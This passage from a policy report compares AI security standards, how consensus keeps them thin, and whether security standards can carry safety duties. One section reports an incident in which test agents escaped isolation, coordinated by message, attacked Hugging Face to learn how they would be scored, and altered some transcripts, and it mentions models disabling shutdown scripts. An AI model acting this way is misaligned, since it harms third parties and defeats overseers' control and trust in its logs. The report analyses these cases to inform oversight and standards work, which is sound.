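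| Agreement is quick when little money is at stake | Easy, right | Easy, wrong | Hard, right | Easy, right | Easy, wrong | Hard, right |
| A government pushes the text through | Easy, right | – | Easy, wrong | – | Easy, wrong | Easy, wrong |

Some of these predictions are judgement calls, which are easier to make fit when you already know the outcome. For example, someone could argue that ETSI's baseline has high commercial stakes because large customers may start to demand it, and the commercial explanation's prediction would then be wrong. The table includes Simon and Speck and WAPI partly because they failed, and neither case was about AI. The number of correct predictions in each row therefore matters less than the cases on which the explanations disagree.

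### Where the explanations disagree

The slow progress of prEN 18282 counts against any explanation based on subject matter alone. The standard protects systems in much the same way as ETSI's baseline and raises no more disputes about free speech or fairness than that baseline does, yet it didn't advance faster than JTC 21's other work.

A defender of the knowledge explanation could reasonably reply that the draft had to set out tests and countermeasures for attacks on AI that older methods cover poorly, so engineers had less to draw on than the word "cybersecurity" suggests. The explanation is then plausible, but only for the parts of a standard that existing knowledge already covers, not for security as a whole.

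ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 show that an AI standard outside security can come early if it describes how an organisation should run a process, even when, like EN 18286, it has legal effect. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) judges process and management standards, such as those for incident response plans, to be among the best suited to an agreement that includes the United States and China. It considers safety thresholds better suited to like-minded countries. This judgement fits the case of ISO/IEC 42001, but it was made after that standard came out and is not a test of the explanation.

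Government sponsorship is a poor explanation for the cases where governments pushed hardest. The NSA promoted Simon and Speck, and the Chinese government backed WAPI, but both efforts failed. The Commission requested prEN 18282 and set its deadline, but the text is late. Sponsorship seems to help when other countries have little objection to a text, as with ETSI's baseline, but it doesn't overcome their objections.

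Every explanation that predicts an outcome for Simon and Speck, including the legal and commercial ones, predicts the wrong one. The ciphers bound nobody, and the experts were arguing about whether the NSA could break them rather than who would profit. The self-protection explanation can account for this if it also includes a state's interest in keeping access to its rivals' systems, which gives those rivals a reason for suspicion. But this amendment is partly based on the Simon and Speck case, so that case can't also confirm it. WAPI is a fairer test, and the worries about its undisclosed algorithms support the amended explanation.

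ISO/IEC 27090 also contradicts every explanation that makes a prediction about it. It had an experienced committee, no legal force and little obvious money at stake, but it was still slow. As with prEN 18282, its drafters had to write a lot of new material about individual attacks, whereas ETSI started from a text that British and American officials had largely written. The amount left to write explains the difference in speed between these three security standards better than any of the seven explanations. It doesn't explain WAPI or Simon and Speck, whose designers had finished their work before ISO and IEC considered it.

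When nobody strongly objects to a text, how long agreement takes probably depends largely on how much the committee still has to write and check. Opposition probably arises when the text could lose companies a market or give a rival's spies access, and then even a finished text can fail.

### What can't be told apart

The legal and commercial explanations make the same prediction in all six cases, so the table can't separate them. Simcoe found that commercial conflict delays voluntary standards, so that kind of delay doesn't require legal force. No comparable study isolates the effect of legal force, and legal force may slow committees mainly by putting more money at stake.

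The table can't rule out a supporting role for shared interests or for the lack of disputes about values. Both are present in all five security cases, so they can't explain why some went better than others. They could still make security easier to agree on than fairness, which none of the six cases covers.

Several kinds of evidence would help:

- **Legal force or money:** A legally required form for reporting AI incidents that favoured no supplier would have legal force but low commercial stakes. If committees struggled to agree on it, that would point to legal force. A voluntary standard built around one company's patented method would test the opposite combination.
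- **Subject or organisation:** ETSI could take a voluntary safety baseline with an equally complete draft through the same procedure. If it also took about eight months, security as a subject would have contributed little to the speed of EN 304 223.
- **The dispute inside JTC 21:** The enquiry comments on the security and risk management drafts would show whether national bodies objected to the cost, the legal meaning or the technical content.
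- **Sponsorship:** Researchers could count the British and American editors and proposals in SC 27 and SC 42 before and after 2025. A shift towards SC 27 would suggest that the new names reflected a real change in where governments put their effort.

Simcoe could measure conflict across thousands of drafts because the IETF publicly archives its mailing lists and old drafts. A similar study of AI standards would need the start date of each SC 42 project, the number of comments on each draft, and each commenter's employer.

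## Does the need for consensus keep these standards thin?

A committee can avoid disputes by requiring very little, so easy agreement on a standard may indicate a weak text. The AI security standards finished so far partly fit this pattern. ETSI's baseline contains many requirements but few that a company could clearly fail, and ISO/IEC 27090 contains only guidance. The need for consensus is probably one cause. Another is that engineers still lack good ways to measure many defences. JTC 21 is attempting a more demanding text, even though it also needs agreement from European national bodies.

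### Easy treaties and easy music

In the early 1990s, several scholars of international law observed that states mostly keep their treaties, even when nobody threatens to punish them. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted this but thought it proved little, because states choose which treaties to make.

They illustrated this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the orchestras in her district. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. In the same way, a treaty that everyone keeps may require only what everyone finds easy.

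Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements are harder to sustain because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each state knows that cheating will bring two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

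Downs and colleagues found that many well-known agreements were shallow. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the number of launchers but let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Mediterranean countries reached consensus on a plan against pollution by removing any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution then increased. Some later arms treaties made deep cuts without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues suspected that these cuts were less deep than they looked, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and would probably not have kept its old arsenal anyway.

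The theory predicts that countries will agree most readily on AI security standards that match what companies already do. A more demanding standard should take longer, attract fewer countries or need enforcement. The theory fits imperfectly, because a country that votes for a standard doesn't promise to apply it, and companies do most of the complying. The theory also concerns agreements that states are tempted to break. A company that benefits from protecting its own model has less reason to cheat, so a shallow security standard can still give buyers and suppliers a common reference.

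*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a statistical study of world trade agreements, separates the depth that members accept on paper from the depth that shows in their behaviour. To measure depth in behaviour for an AI security standard, researchers would need to know what companies did before and after adopting it. If 90 out of 100 developers already published a vulnerability policy, a requirement to publish one would change the behaviour of at most ten, however strict its wording. From the text alone, researchers can judge only how thin a standard is on paper. That depends on how much it covers, how much of it is compulsory, whether anyone can measure compliance, and whether anyone checks.

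### The 72 provisions of EN 304 223

EN 304 223, the European baseline, covers AI systems, including generative AI, from design to disposal. It leaves out systems that academics build only for research and never deploy. Its thirteen principles contain 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 contain "shall" (four of them also contain "should") and 23 contain only "should".

| Principle | With "shall" | Only "should" |
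|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats | 4 | 1 |
| 2. Design for security as well as performance | 8 | 1 |
| 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
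| 10. Communicate with users and others affected | 4 | 1 |
| 11. Maintain updates and patches | 2 | 2 |
| 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |

Two-thirds of the standard's provisions are compulsory for anyone who claims to follow it, so it isn't thin by that measure. But only three of the ten provisions on testing and monitoring are compulsory, compared with 46 of the other 62. For example, a hospital that runs a chatbot has to log what the system and its users do, but the standard only recommends that it analyse the logs for signs of an attack. The standard also recommends independent security testers but doesn't require them. Companies therefore have more freedom over how they check their protections than over how they set them up.

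The provisions also differ in how easily an outsider could judge compliance. One that is easy to test is "Developers shall release cryptographic hashes for model components", which applies to components that a developer makes available to others. A developer that has published no hash for such a component has not complied.

Another ETSI provision requires developers to use "proportionate protections" for any training data or model weights that might be confidential. It is the only provision that mentions model weights by name. One developer might keep its weights on an ordinary server behind a password, while another keeps them in sealed hardware and requires two people to approve any access. Both could call their protections proportionate, and an auditor would have no agreed basis for contradicting either.

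Some requirements look strict but leave the difficult judgement to the company. Developers and operators must ensure their systems can withstand adversarial attacks. Taken literally, this could be impossible for a chatbot, since prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The standard gives no number, so an auditor would have to decide how much resistance is enough. Developers must also test every model they release as part of a security assessment, but the standard sets no minimum score. Operators may consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they choose controls.

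A separate ETSI document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing whether a system conforms to EN 304 223. The standard lists that document among the references a company doesn't need in order to comply. Customers can ask for an independent assessment, but the standard doesn't require one.

### What ISO/IEC 27090 leaves out

ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), requires much less of companies because it is guidance. According to its scope, it only "aims to provide information", so companies are free to ignore its advice and auditors have nothing to certify. Its roughly one page on each attack may still help engineers who don't know about attacks such as model inversion.

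SC 27 dropped "failures" from the standard's scope, apparently after national bodies received the enquiry draft rather than during the long gap before the enquiry. The abstract of that draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for addressing security threats to artificial intelligence systems* (2025), still included the word. Some national bodies may have objected to it, but SC 27 may also have wanted to avoid overlapping with SC 42's work on safety and reliability.

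The resulting standard focuses on deliberate attacks, which ISO27001security criticizes. It mainly addresses the concerns of an AI system's owner, and does little to address those of users or bystanders. If criminals use a hospital's chatbot to write convincing fraudulent emails, the recipients are harmed, while the hospital's records and model may be untouched. The standard also doesn't specifically cover AI systems that attack other AI systems, or the severe AI risks that more than 200 experts assessed in an MIT study.

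Some of this criticism faults a security standard for not being a safety standard. Covering every harm from AI would have been a much larger task for SC 27, and other committees were already working on many of those harms. Leaving out insider attacks is harder to defend, because they are a security threat under almost any definition.

In a June 2026 post, the same critic, ISO27001security, says it is unsure why the focus is so narrow, but it doesn't blame disagreement between countries. It points out that an ISO standard takes three years or more to prepare, while AI risks and controls change daily, and that ISO improves its standards in later editions. A committee can write a thin text simply because its members don't want to commit to details that may be out of date before publication.

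### A more ambitious draft

JTC 21's security draft, prEN 18282, is an attempt to go further. It is meant to support the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, and its scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its purpose. If the final text contains good criteria, a provider and an auditor could use them to reach the same verdict on a defence against data poisoning, instead of each relying on their own view of what is proportionate.

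The draft has a whole clause on verification and testing. It covers red teaming and resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, and leaks of confidential information. It also covers when to repeat tests during a system's life and how much testers should assume an attacker knows. That assumption greatly affects the result. The hospital's chatbot might resist an attacker who can only type questions but fail against one who has studied a copy of the model.

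Even so, acceptance criteria take up only part of one page in a draft of more than fifty. Providers may also use other measures if they can justify them. CEN-CENELEC aim for "appropriate" resilience and acknowledge that no measure can stop every attack. Some flexibility is sensible, because the same test wouldn't suit a chatbot and a system that reads X-rays. But each exception gives a provider another way to argue that it has done enough.

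| | EN 304 223 | ISO/IEC 27090 | prEN 18282 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | AI security from design to disposal | Deliberate attacks specific to AI | Security risks specific to AI, mainly in high-risk systems |
| **Obligation** | 49 provisions with "shall", 23 with only "should" | Guidance | Requirements, with legal effect if the Commission cites the standard |
| **Measurability** | A few precise provisions and many general ones | About a page of advice on each attack | Objective criteria and several kinds of test |
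| **Checking** | Separate guidance on assessment | Nothing to certify | Tests and documentation that a provider can show to an authority |

In Europe, the order of difficulty fits what Downs and colleagues would expect. The voluntary baseline passed quickly, and the draft with tests and legal consequences took much longer to reach a public enquiry. ISO/IEC 27090 doesn't fit this pattern, because it requires the least and was also slow.

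Their different purposes probably help explain why prEN 18282 is more ambitious than EN 304 223. The number of countries can't explain it, because a similar set of European national bodies votes on both. DSIT and the NCSC wrote the code behind EN 304 223 as a baseline for organisations of every kind, and a small clinic would struggle to follow a test manual for specialists. The Commission asked JTC 21 for a standard that could support a law. A vague text would have been easier to agree on but much less useful.

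ISO/IEC 27090 also had "guidance" in its title while it was still a draft. If SC 27's members settled on guidance at the start, they had no need to argue about requirements later. The lack of a recorded dispute over binding requirements therefore doesn't show that members would have accepted them.

### Whether more countries make a weaker text

Downs and colleagues suggest that this may be why many deeply cooperative agreements have few members. A simple voting example makes the idea plausible. Suppose eleven countries are numbered by how demanding a standard they want, with country 1 wanting the most demanding. Each votes against any text more demanding than the one it wants and accepts any other. Under simple majority rule, the most demanding text that can pass is the one country 6 wants.

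The final ISO/IEC votes make it harder to pass a demanding text, because no more than a quarter of the votes may be against it. If all eleven countries vote, a text can pass with at most two against. If the countries are numbered from most to least demanding, the text can be no stricter than country 9 will accept. If the five most demanding countries wrote a standard by themselves under the same rules, it could pass with only one against, so the limit would be what country 4 will accept. Seeking consensus before the vote could weaken the text further, because the committee also tries to satisfy countries 10 and 11.

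Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that this problem arises only when every member has to adopt the same policy. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, let members emit different amounts. If a reluctant country can accept a small cut while others make larger ones, its presence doesn't force the others to do less. In his model, excluding it only reduces the number of countries that cooperate.

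ISO and IEC publish one text for the whole world, but committees can write it so that countries don't all have to accept the same policy. They can turn a disputed requirement into a recommendation, or let countries add their own rules, as China does alongside its adopted version of ISO/IEC 27001. They can also define several levels of protection and let each government or customer choose one. An AI security standard with a basic level for a shop's chatbot and a much stricter one for the most capable models might lose fewer votes than a single strict text.

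Countries may still refuse to rely on each other's certificates, even if they agree on the definition of a high level. If a German hospital buys a chatbot that an American laboratory has certified at that level, the hospital has to trust that the laboratory did its job.

### The Common Criteria's retreat to level 2

The need for consensus kept the Common Criteria thin. The Common Criteria is an international method of evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Its ordinary scale has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). At higher levels, the laboratory examines more evidence about the product's design and development and tests it more thoroughly.

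Under an arrangement from May 2000, member countries recognised each other's certificates. This saves companies from paying to repeat an evaluation for every market. The testing company atsec (2012) explained that recognition spreads the cost of an evaluation across a larger market, while a customer who wants one outside the arrangement has to pay the full cost. At that time, members recognised evaluations up to EAL4.

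In September 2012, the arrangement's management committee published a plan to change this. A November presentation, CARDIS (2012), described the plan as a "retreat to EAL2" for most types of product, but not for smart cards or payment terminals. One reason it gave was that EAL4 might mean something different for a smart card than for a larger product. atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) accused the committee of failing to set a common, sufficiently high standard for evaluations, and inferred that some countries no longer trusted the others' certificates at the levels they had previously accepted.

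Members ratified the new arrangement on 8 September 2014. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, they now recognize ordinary certificates only up to EAL2. Certificates issued before that date remained valid under the old terms.

China did not belong to the arrangement, so rivalry between Washington and Beijing can't explain the retreat. The members were mostly on good terms and had a shared method and fourteen years of practice, but they still reduced what they would accept on trust. The United States and China would probably find it harder to rely on each other's evaluations of AI systems, especially since a false certificate could leave a ministry open to spying.

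The Common Criteria themselves stayed as demanding after the retreat, since laboratories could still evaluate products at EAL4 and above, and governments could still ask for it. Members also agreed to recognise certificates based on collaborative protection profiles, which are shared requirements for a particular type of product. The Common Criteria portal's *News and Events* (2025) shows that one of the groups that maintain these profiles was still seeking public comment on changes to individual tests in 2025. Cyprus joined the arrangement that August. Countries gave up some general assurance for more specific tests, so evaluations of some products may have become easier to compare.

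European countries also had a smaller agreement, SOG-IS (2010), with an annex on technical domains. It allowed recognition at higher levels, particularly for products such as smart cards. This fits the idea that a smaller group can agree to more, but smart card laboratories and manufacturers had also worked together on the same attacks for years. The 2012 presentation recommended copying their model, with expert communities for each technology.

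AI would be harder to evaluate this way than smart cards. A card's design may stay the same for years, while a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot every few months. EN 304 223 recommends treating a major update as a new version and testing it again. Without a new test, a certificate that took six months to earn could describe a model that customers no longer use.

### Could rivals write down how to protect model weights?

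The most serious omission from these standards is how to protect the weights of a very capable model from a foreign intelligence service. The baseline's "proportionate protections" could cover this, but they don't specify an attacker or a level of defence. ISO/IEC 27090 gives advice on model theft but leaves ordinary security to older standards. In prEN 18282, confidentiality attacks work through a system's outputs, responses or interfaces, such as when an outsider asks a model thousands of questions to build a copy of it, and conventional cybersecurity is outside the standard's scope.

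A spy can break into a data centre and copy a model's weights without ever querying the model. This kind of theft is covered mostly by conventional standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which let each company decide what risk to accept. A company may reasonably choose protections that work against criminals but not against a state that can bribe employees or tamper with equipment before delivery. The theft could also harm the country much more than the company, since the thief's government might use the model for military purposes.

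American and Chinese delegates would have trouble writing the missing standard together. An American expert who knows how the NSA enters foreign data centres couldn't propose a countermeasure without hinting to Chinese colleagues at the method. But leaving it out would keep American companies that relied on the standard exposed to anyone else who used the method. Chinese experts would be in the same position. Each side would also distrust the other's proposals, as experts distrusted Simon and Speck.

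Some strong measures reveal very little, though. One is a limit on how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is ten gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to send them out through that connection. A million chatbot answers of two kilobytes each come to only two gigabytes, so the service could keep running. Anyone can understand this rule and check the arithmetic without knowing any particular agency's methods.

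The limit wouldn't be enough by itself, because a thief might compress the file, carry a disk out of the building or tamper with the device that counts the data. A standard could also bar employees from copying the weights without a colleague's approval and require the company to hire outsiders to try to steal them. These measures are all specific enough to test, and they are the kind of high-level protocol that Bucknall and colleagues thought rivals could share.

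Rivals could therefore write a more demanding text than they have so far, but they would struggle to check that anyone followed it. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors examine the security of its best AI laboratory, because they would learn what they needed to know to steal from it. Each country would have to certify its own companies, and the other would have to decide whether to believe the certificates, which the Common Criteria countries found difficult even for ordinary products.

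### What an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can prove

ISO/IEC 27001 shows that a standard can have very broad support and still be subject to regular checks. But auditors mainly check the process. If the hospital has assessed the risk of someone stealing its chatbot's model, recorded why it accepts that risk and reviewed the decision on time, it can keep its certificate without making the theft any harder.

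It is much less clear whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches, because counting breaches can mislead. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 certified companies report a breach in a year, compared with 30 in every 1,000 without a certificate. The certificate might have prevented ten breaches. But companies choose whether to seek a certificate and which parts of the business it covers, and those that already had good security would find it easier to get certified, so they might have had fewer breaches anyway.

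Bias can also make certification look less effective than it is. Certified companies may keep better logs and notice intrusions that others miss, and companies that hold valuable data have more reason both to get certified and to expect attacks. A better study would follow companies before and after certification, compare them with similar companies certified later, and count breaches the same way for all of them. A similar study could eventually test the AI standards, but ISO/IEC 27090 has been out for less than two months, and companies can't be certified against it.

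### From a voluntary code to British law

A thin standard can be strengthened later. Britain's information security standard began as recommendations in the 1990s. The British Standards Institution later added a second part with requirements, which became the basis of ISO/IEC 27001. A more recent example is EN 303 645, ETSI's standard for internet-connected consumer devices, which followed nearly the same route as the AI baseline.

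Many of these devices used to leave the factory with the same password, often one that anyone could look up. In 2016, malicious software called Mirai tried a short list of such passwords and took control of hundreds of thousands of devices, which its operators used to knock large websites offline. Owners often noticed nothing, so they had little reason to demand better security, and manufacturers had little reason to pay for it. Self-interest alone was therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

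The British government published a voluntary code with thirteen guidelines in October 2018. ETSI turned it into a technical specification in February 2019 and a European Standard in June 2020. Parliament passed a law on product security in 2022, and the duties it places on manufacturers, importers and distributors took effect on 29 April 2024. A company that breaches them can be fined up to £10 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

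The law made only a small part of the code compulsory:

- a device can't have a universal default password or one that is easy to guess
- the manufacturer has to tell people how to report security problems
- the manufacturer has to state the minimum period for which it will provide security updates

A manufacturer can meet these duties by following the matching provisions of EN 303 645. The other provisions, such as those on storing data securely, remained voluntary under this law.

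An inspector can check the compulsory provisions without relying on anyone's judgement. The inspector can buy two doorbells and see whether they share a password, then look on the manufacturer's website for a contact address and an end date for updates. The provisions are also cheap to follow, and importers can't easily avoid them because the devices have to enter the British market. Britain didn't need any other country's consent to make them compulsory. The earlier European Standard probably helped by giving manufacturers time to adapt and a text they could use in several countries.

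Downs and colleagues describe a similar change in the rules on oil pollution from ships. Until 1978, international rules mainly limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where inspectors rarely saw what happened, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then began to require special ballast tanks, which keep seawater separate from oil. Officials in port could easily see whether a ship had them and detain it if it didn't. One day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, much more than a typical fine, so compliance became almost perfect even though the equipment was expensive.

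A few provisions of EN 304 223 could go through the same process. A government could require developers to publish hashes for the model components they share, keep records of where their public training data came from, and publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. An inspector could check the hashes and the reporting policy from outside the company. The standard already words these provisions as requirements, using "shall", so legislators would only need to choose which ones to adopt and set a penalty.

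They couldn't do the same with "proportionate protections" for model weights without first deciding what the phrase means. Even then, an inspector couldn't buy a data centre and take it apart like a product from a shop. Britain could demand access to a laboratory in London, but for one in California or Hangzhou it would have to rely on the word of another government or an outside auditor.

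## Can security standards carry safety requirements?

Security standards can include safety requirements that limit what an AI system can do or let people stop it, and several projects are working toward this. The standards help much less when a system gives bad advice or makes unfair decisions while doing only what it is allowed to do. Security and safety overlap most often in standards for AI agents, because a hijacked agent and one that goes wrong on its own can do the same damage.

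### Safety duties in China's agent standard

TC260's planned mandatory standard for AI agents includes human intervention in high-risk operations, blocking of abnormal behaviour, and emergency shutdown, according to SESEC. Suppose the hospital replaces its chatbot with an agent that can order medicines, and the agent tries to order ten times the usual amount of morphine. An attacker may have planted the instruction, or the agent may have misplaced a decimal point. If the hospital's software holds every unusually large order until a pharmacist approves it, the pharmacist can stop this one without knowing the cause.

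A second TC260 proposal, on the data that agents handle, is similar. It would require checks each time an agent retrieves data, calls a tool or writes to its long-term memory. Where necessary, two people would have to confirm actions in automated high-risk operations and in work involving critical infrastructure or state authorities.

The notice approving the agent standard, 国家标准委 (2026), is dated 27 June and gives the drafters eighteen months, which would take them to the end of 2027. That is the longest schedule among its 29 mandatory standards. Most of the others cover the safety of machines such as saws, compressors and farm equipment. Their Chinese titles use *anquan*, as does the title of the agent standard, where the notice's English translation of the word is "security".

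Yi reports that the standard focuses on agent products and services for the public, so agents that a company runs only in its own tests would probably fall outside it. Yi also lists "intent deviation", where an agent departs from what its user meant, among the threats that motivated the project. This is a safety problem if nobody has attacked the agent.

TC260 has been moving towards addressing such problems for some time. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports growing concern about loss of control in the previous edition of the committee's governance framework. The committee has also published a 90-page report on agents, summarised in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Most of the eleven threats it identifies are operational, such as data leaks and failures that spread from one system to another, but its remedies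 include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

The Chinese government released the current framework at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week on 14 September, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The framework covers false answers and biased algorithms as well as data poisoning and stolen models. But a standard labelled as security can also include political content rules, as China's generative AI standard does.

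### SG17's new projects and ETSI's fourth principle

SG17, the ITU's security study group, added 71 projects to its programme in June 2026, and at least a dozen mention AI agents in their titles (ITU, 2026). Two come close to addressing safety: a report on controls "to manage the behavior of single or multiple agentic multi-objective AI systems" and an assessment of how well language models can carry out cyberattacks.

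An assessment of that kind is useful for both security and safety, because a bank can use it to decide how strong its defences need to be and a developer can use it to decide whether a model is safe to release. But Bucknall and colleagues thought this kind of evaluation could force rivals to reveal sensitive information, so SG17 may find it easier to agree on a method than to compare results.

Both projects are technical reports, which contain no requirements. A third project, on autonomous AI agents, is meant to become a full ITU recommendation with technical requirements, under a procedure that includes formally consulting governments. All three are at an early stage, and a title that mentions behaviour doesn't guarantee that the text will contain much about safety.

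SG17 already works on some subjects that concern protecting people more than protecting systems. In June it listed child protection online among its main topics and began work on two standards for checking users' ages. It also set up a group on identity and trust for humans and AI agents, with a chair from the French company Thales and a vice-chair from Huawei.

In Europe, EN 304 223 has a principle on human responsibility, but only one of its five provisions is a requirement. ETSI recommends that developers and operators make human oversight possible, and that developers design systems whose outputs people can easily assess. Developers or operators must build and maintain technical measures to make oversight work only "where human oversight is a risk control". A hospital that doesn't count oversight among its risk controls could therefore meet the standard without giving any doctor the power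 to overrule its system.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The test measured how well agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI invited two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done.

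*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. The trouble usually began when a mistake in the test made an agent's task impossible and the agent looked for a way to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

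Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also disguised their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained small alterations.

These figures are estimates. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and a small part of the agents' activity was missing from their data. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they also relied heavily on AI, including an agent that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. The researchers didn't believe this agent had deceived them, but had no way to confirm that it hadn't.

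For Hugging Face, this was a cyberattack, and its ordinary defences mattered as much as they would have against a human intruder. At OpenAI, no outsider had poisoned the training data or tricked the agents with a hidden instruction, so there was no attack on the AI system for a security standard to prevent. A standard meant to stop these agents from harming others would be a safety standard, but most of its measures, such as isolation, permissions and logs, would come from security.

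TC260 deals with this overlap by describing such behaviour under two headings: the risk that a model breaks rules to complete a task, and the threat to cybersecurity from an agent that has a legitimate goal but independently forms an intention to attack.

Other Chinese specialists make a similar distinction. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, told a July conference that agents extend the risk from technical failure to loss of control over decisions, the Economic Daily reported. He added that identity-based checks may fail when an agent operates a system much as a person would. In a Legal Daily commentary on 4 December, Zhao Jingwu places attacks by out-of-control agents under cybersecurity duties. He warns that agents can search for weaknesses and try passwords without tiring, while defenders still depend on people.

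A barrier that stops almost every attempt can still fail when many agents try to get past it. Suppose it stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts, and each attempt is independent. A person who tries ten times has about a 1 per cent chance of getting through. If 1,200 agents try ten times each, about twelve attempts should succeed. Agents that can message each other need only one success.

### Which clauses would have applied

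EN 304 223 is voluntary, and its drafters mainly had outside attackers in mind. Several of its provisions would still have been relevant to OpenAI's test.

| Provision | Force | Bearing on the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems | "Shall" | The agents found each other through a shared service for installing software |
| Separate the development environment with technical controls | "Shall" | The isolation failed, but the provision covers development and tuning and doesn't mention evaluation |
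| Log what the system does | "Shall" | The transcripts let researchers reconstruct events, though agents had altered some |
| Analyse logs for unexpected behaviour | "Should" | Earlier analysis might have revealed the messages |
| Create and test an incident plan | "Shall" | OpenAI had seen agents break out of test environments as early as May, according to Axios |
| Make human oversight possible | "Should" | Staff could have paused the test |
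| Help those affected by an incident | "Should" | Hugging Face was the victim |

The provisions on detecting problems are mostly advice, like the rest of the standard. OpenAI might also have argued that some of them didn't apply. The requirement to test models before release may not cover a model that a company keeps for internal use, and one of the models in the July test was internal. It is also unclear whether Hugging Face counts as an "affected entity". The standard defines affected entities as people and technologies that AI systems do *not* directly affect. This is probably a drafting error, but the literal definition would exclude the victim of a direct attack.

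ETSI's requirement to analyse threats gives data poisoning and two ways of extracting private information as examples, all of which target the AI system. The standard contains no specific requirement or recommendation that developers consider what their own systems might attack.

The standard also doesn't specifically require developers to keep logs where the system can't change them. A shutdown control can have the same weakness. TC260's framework mentions reports of models that edited or disabled the script meant to stop them. A provision requiring developers to keep logs and shutdown controls where the system can't change them would be short and fairly easy to test. It would also raise no dispute about political content, so American, Chinese and European delegates might well agree on it.

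### Better locks and the same motives

Cotra, one of the researchers who examined the incident, doubts that such measures would be enough, and told Axios that securing test environments alone is a "losing battle". Developers can strengthen the barriers, she argued, but agents will be much more capable in six months, and if their motives are the same they will look just as hard for holes. She wants minimum standards that lead to models without the motive to cheat, and rules that apply to every developer.

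Her argument concerns training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause. If a company rewards its agents for passing tests, and some of those tests are impossible to pass honestly, it may be rewarding cheating unintentionally. It could meet every provision in the table above and still train the next model the same way.

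Containment is still worth having because it limits the harm while researchers look for the cause, and without logs they would have little to investigate. Cotra objects to relying on containment alone. A security standard would become a problem for safety if governments or companies treated it as sufficient.

### Whether security work crowds out safety work

Security work could also hold safety back by using up the limited meeting time and staff that safety standards need. The same few experts often work on several texts at once. Someone who understands attacks on AI agents could probably contribute to a safety standard for them, but may not have time for both.

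SG17's meeting time has become tighter. The group had as many written contributions to discuss in June 2026 as in December 2025, but held between 26 and 35 per cent fewer sessions, depending on which of ITU's two counts is used. If the fall was 35 per cent, the group had about 51 minutes of session time for each contribution, down from 79. These are rough averages, because sessions also deal with other business.

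Scarcity alone doesn't show that security work takes time away from safety work. A new project on AI agents in SG17 competes mainly with that group's projects on mobile networks and electric cars. SC 27 and SC 42 are separate committees, and JTC 21 also divides the work between separate groups. JTC 21 finished its quality management standard before its security draft, but the reverse would be expected if security were displacing safety. A safety project that stalled because its editor had left for a security project would be better evidence, but none of the committees' delays described so far fits that pattern.

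The other argument, a political one, is that once a government has agreed on a security standard, it can announce progress on AI and feel less pressure to act on safety. After an incident like the one in July, for example, it could require stricter isolation of test systems without asking how developers train their agents.

The evidence for this is weak too. The British and American AI bodies changed their names and aims, which is consistent with a shift in attention, but they did so because of their governments' priorities, not because a security standard had been completed. Supporting the argument would require a government to cite a security standard as its reason for delaying or dropping a safety rule. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules doesn't support it, because the security standard was late too.

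### Sorting the problems

A security standard works best when someone can decide in advance which actions are allowed and a control outside the AI system can block or record the rest, but many safety problems don't meet these conditions.

| Problem | Can a security standard address it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with data or the model | Yes | The owner decides who may make changes and can detect others |
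| Unauthorised action by an agent | Mostly | Permissions, approvals and shutdown work whatever caused the action |
| Misuse by a person | Partly | Operators can limit and monitor accounts, but harmful requests may look legitimate |
| Bad advice | No | The system is allowed to answer, and only knowledge of the subject shows that the answer is wrong |
| Biased decisions | No | Someone has to choose which differences between groups are acceptable |
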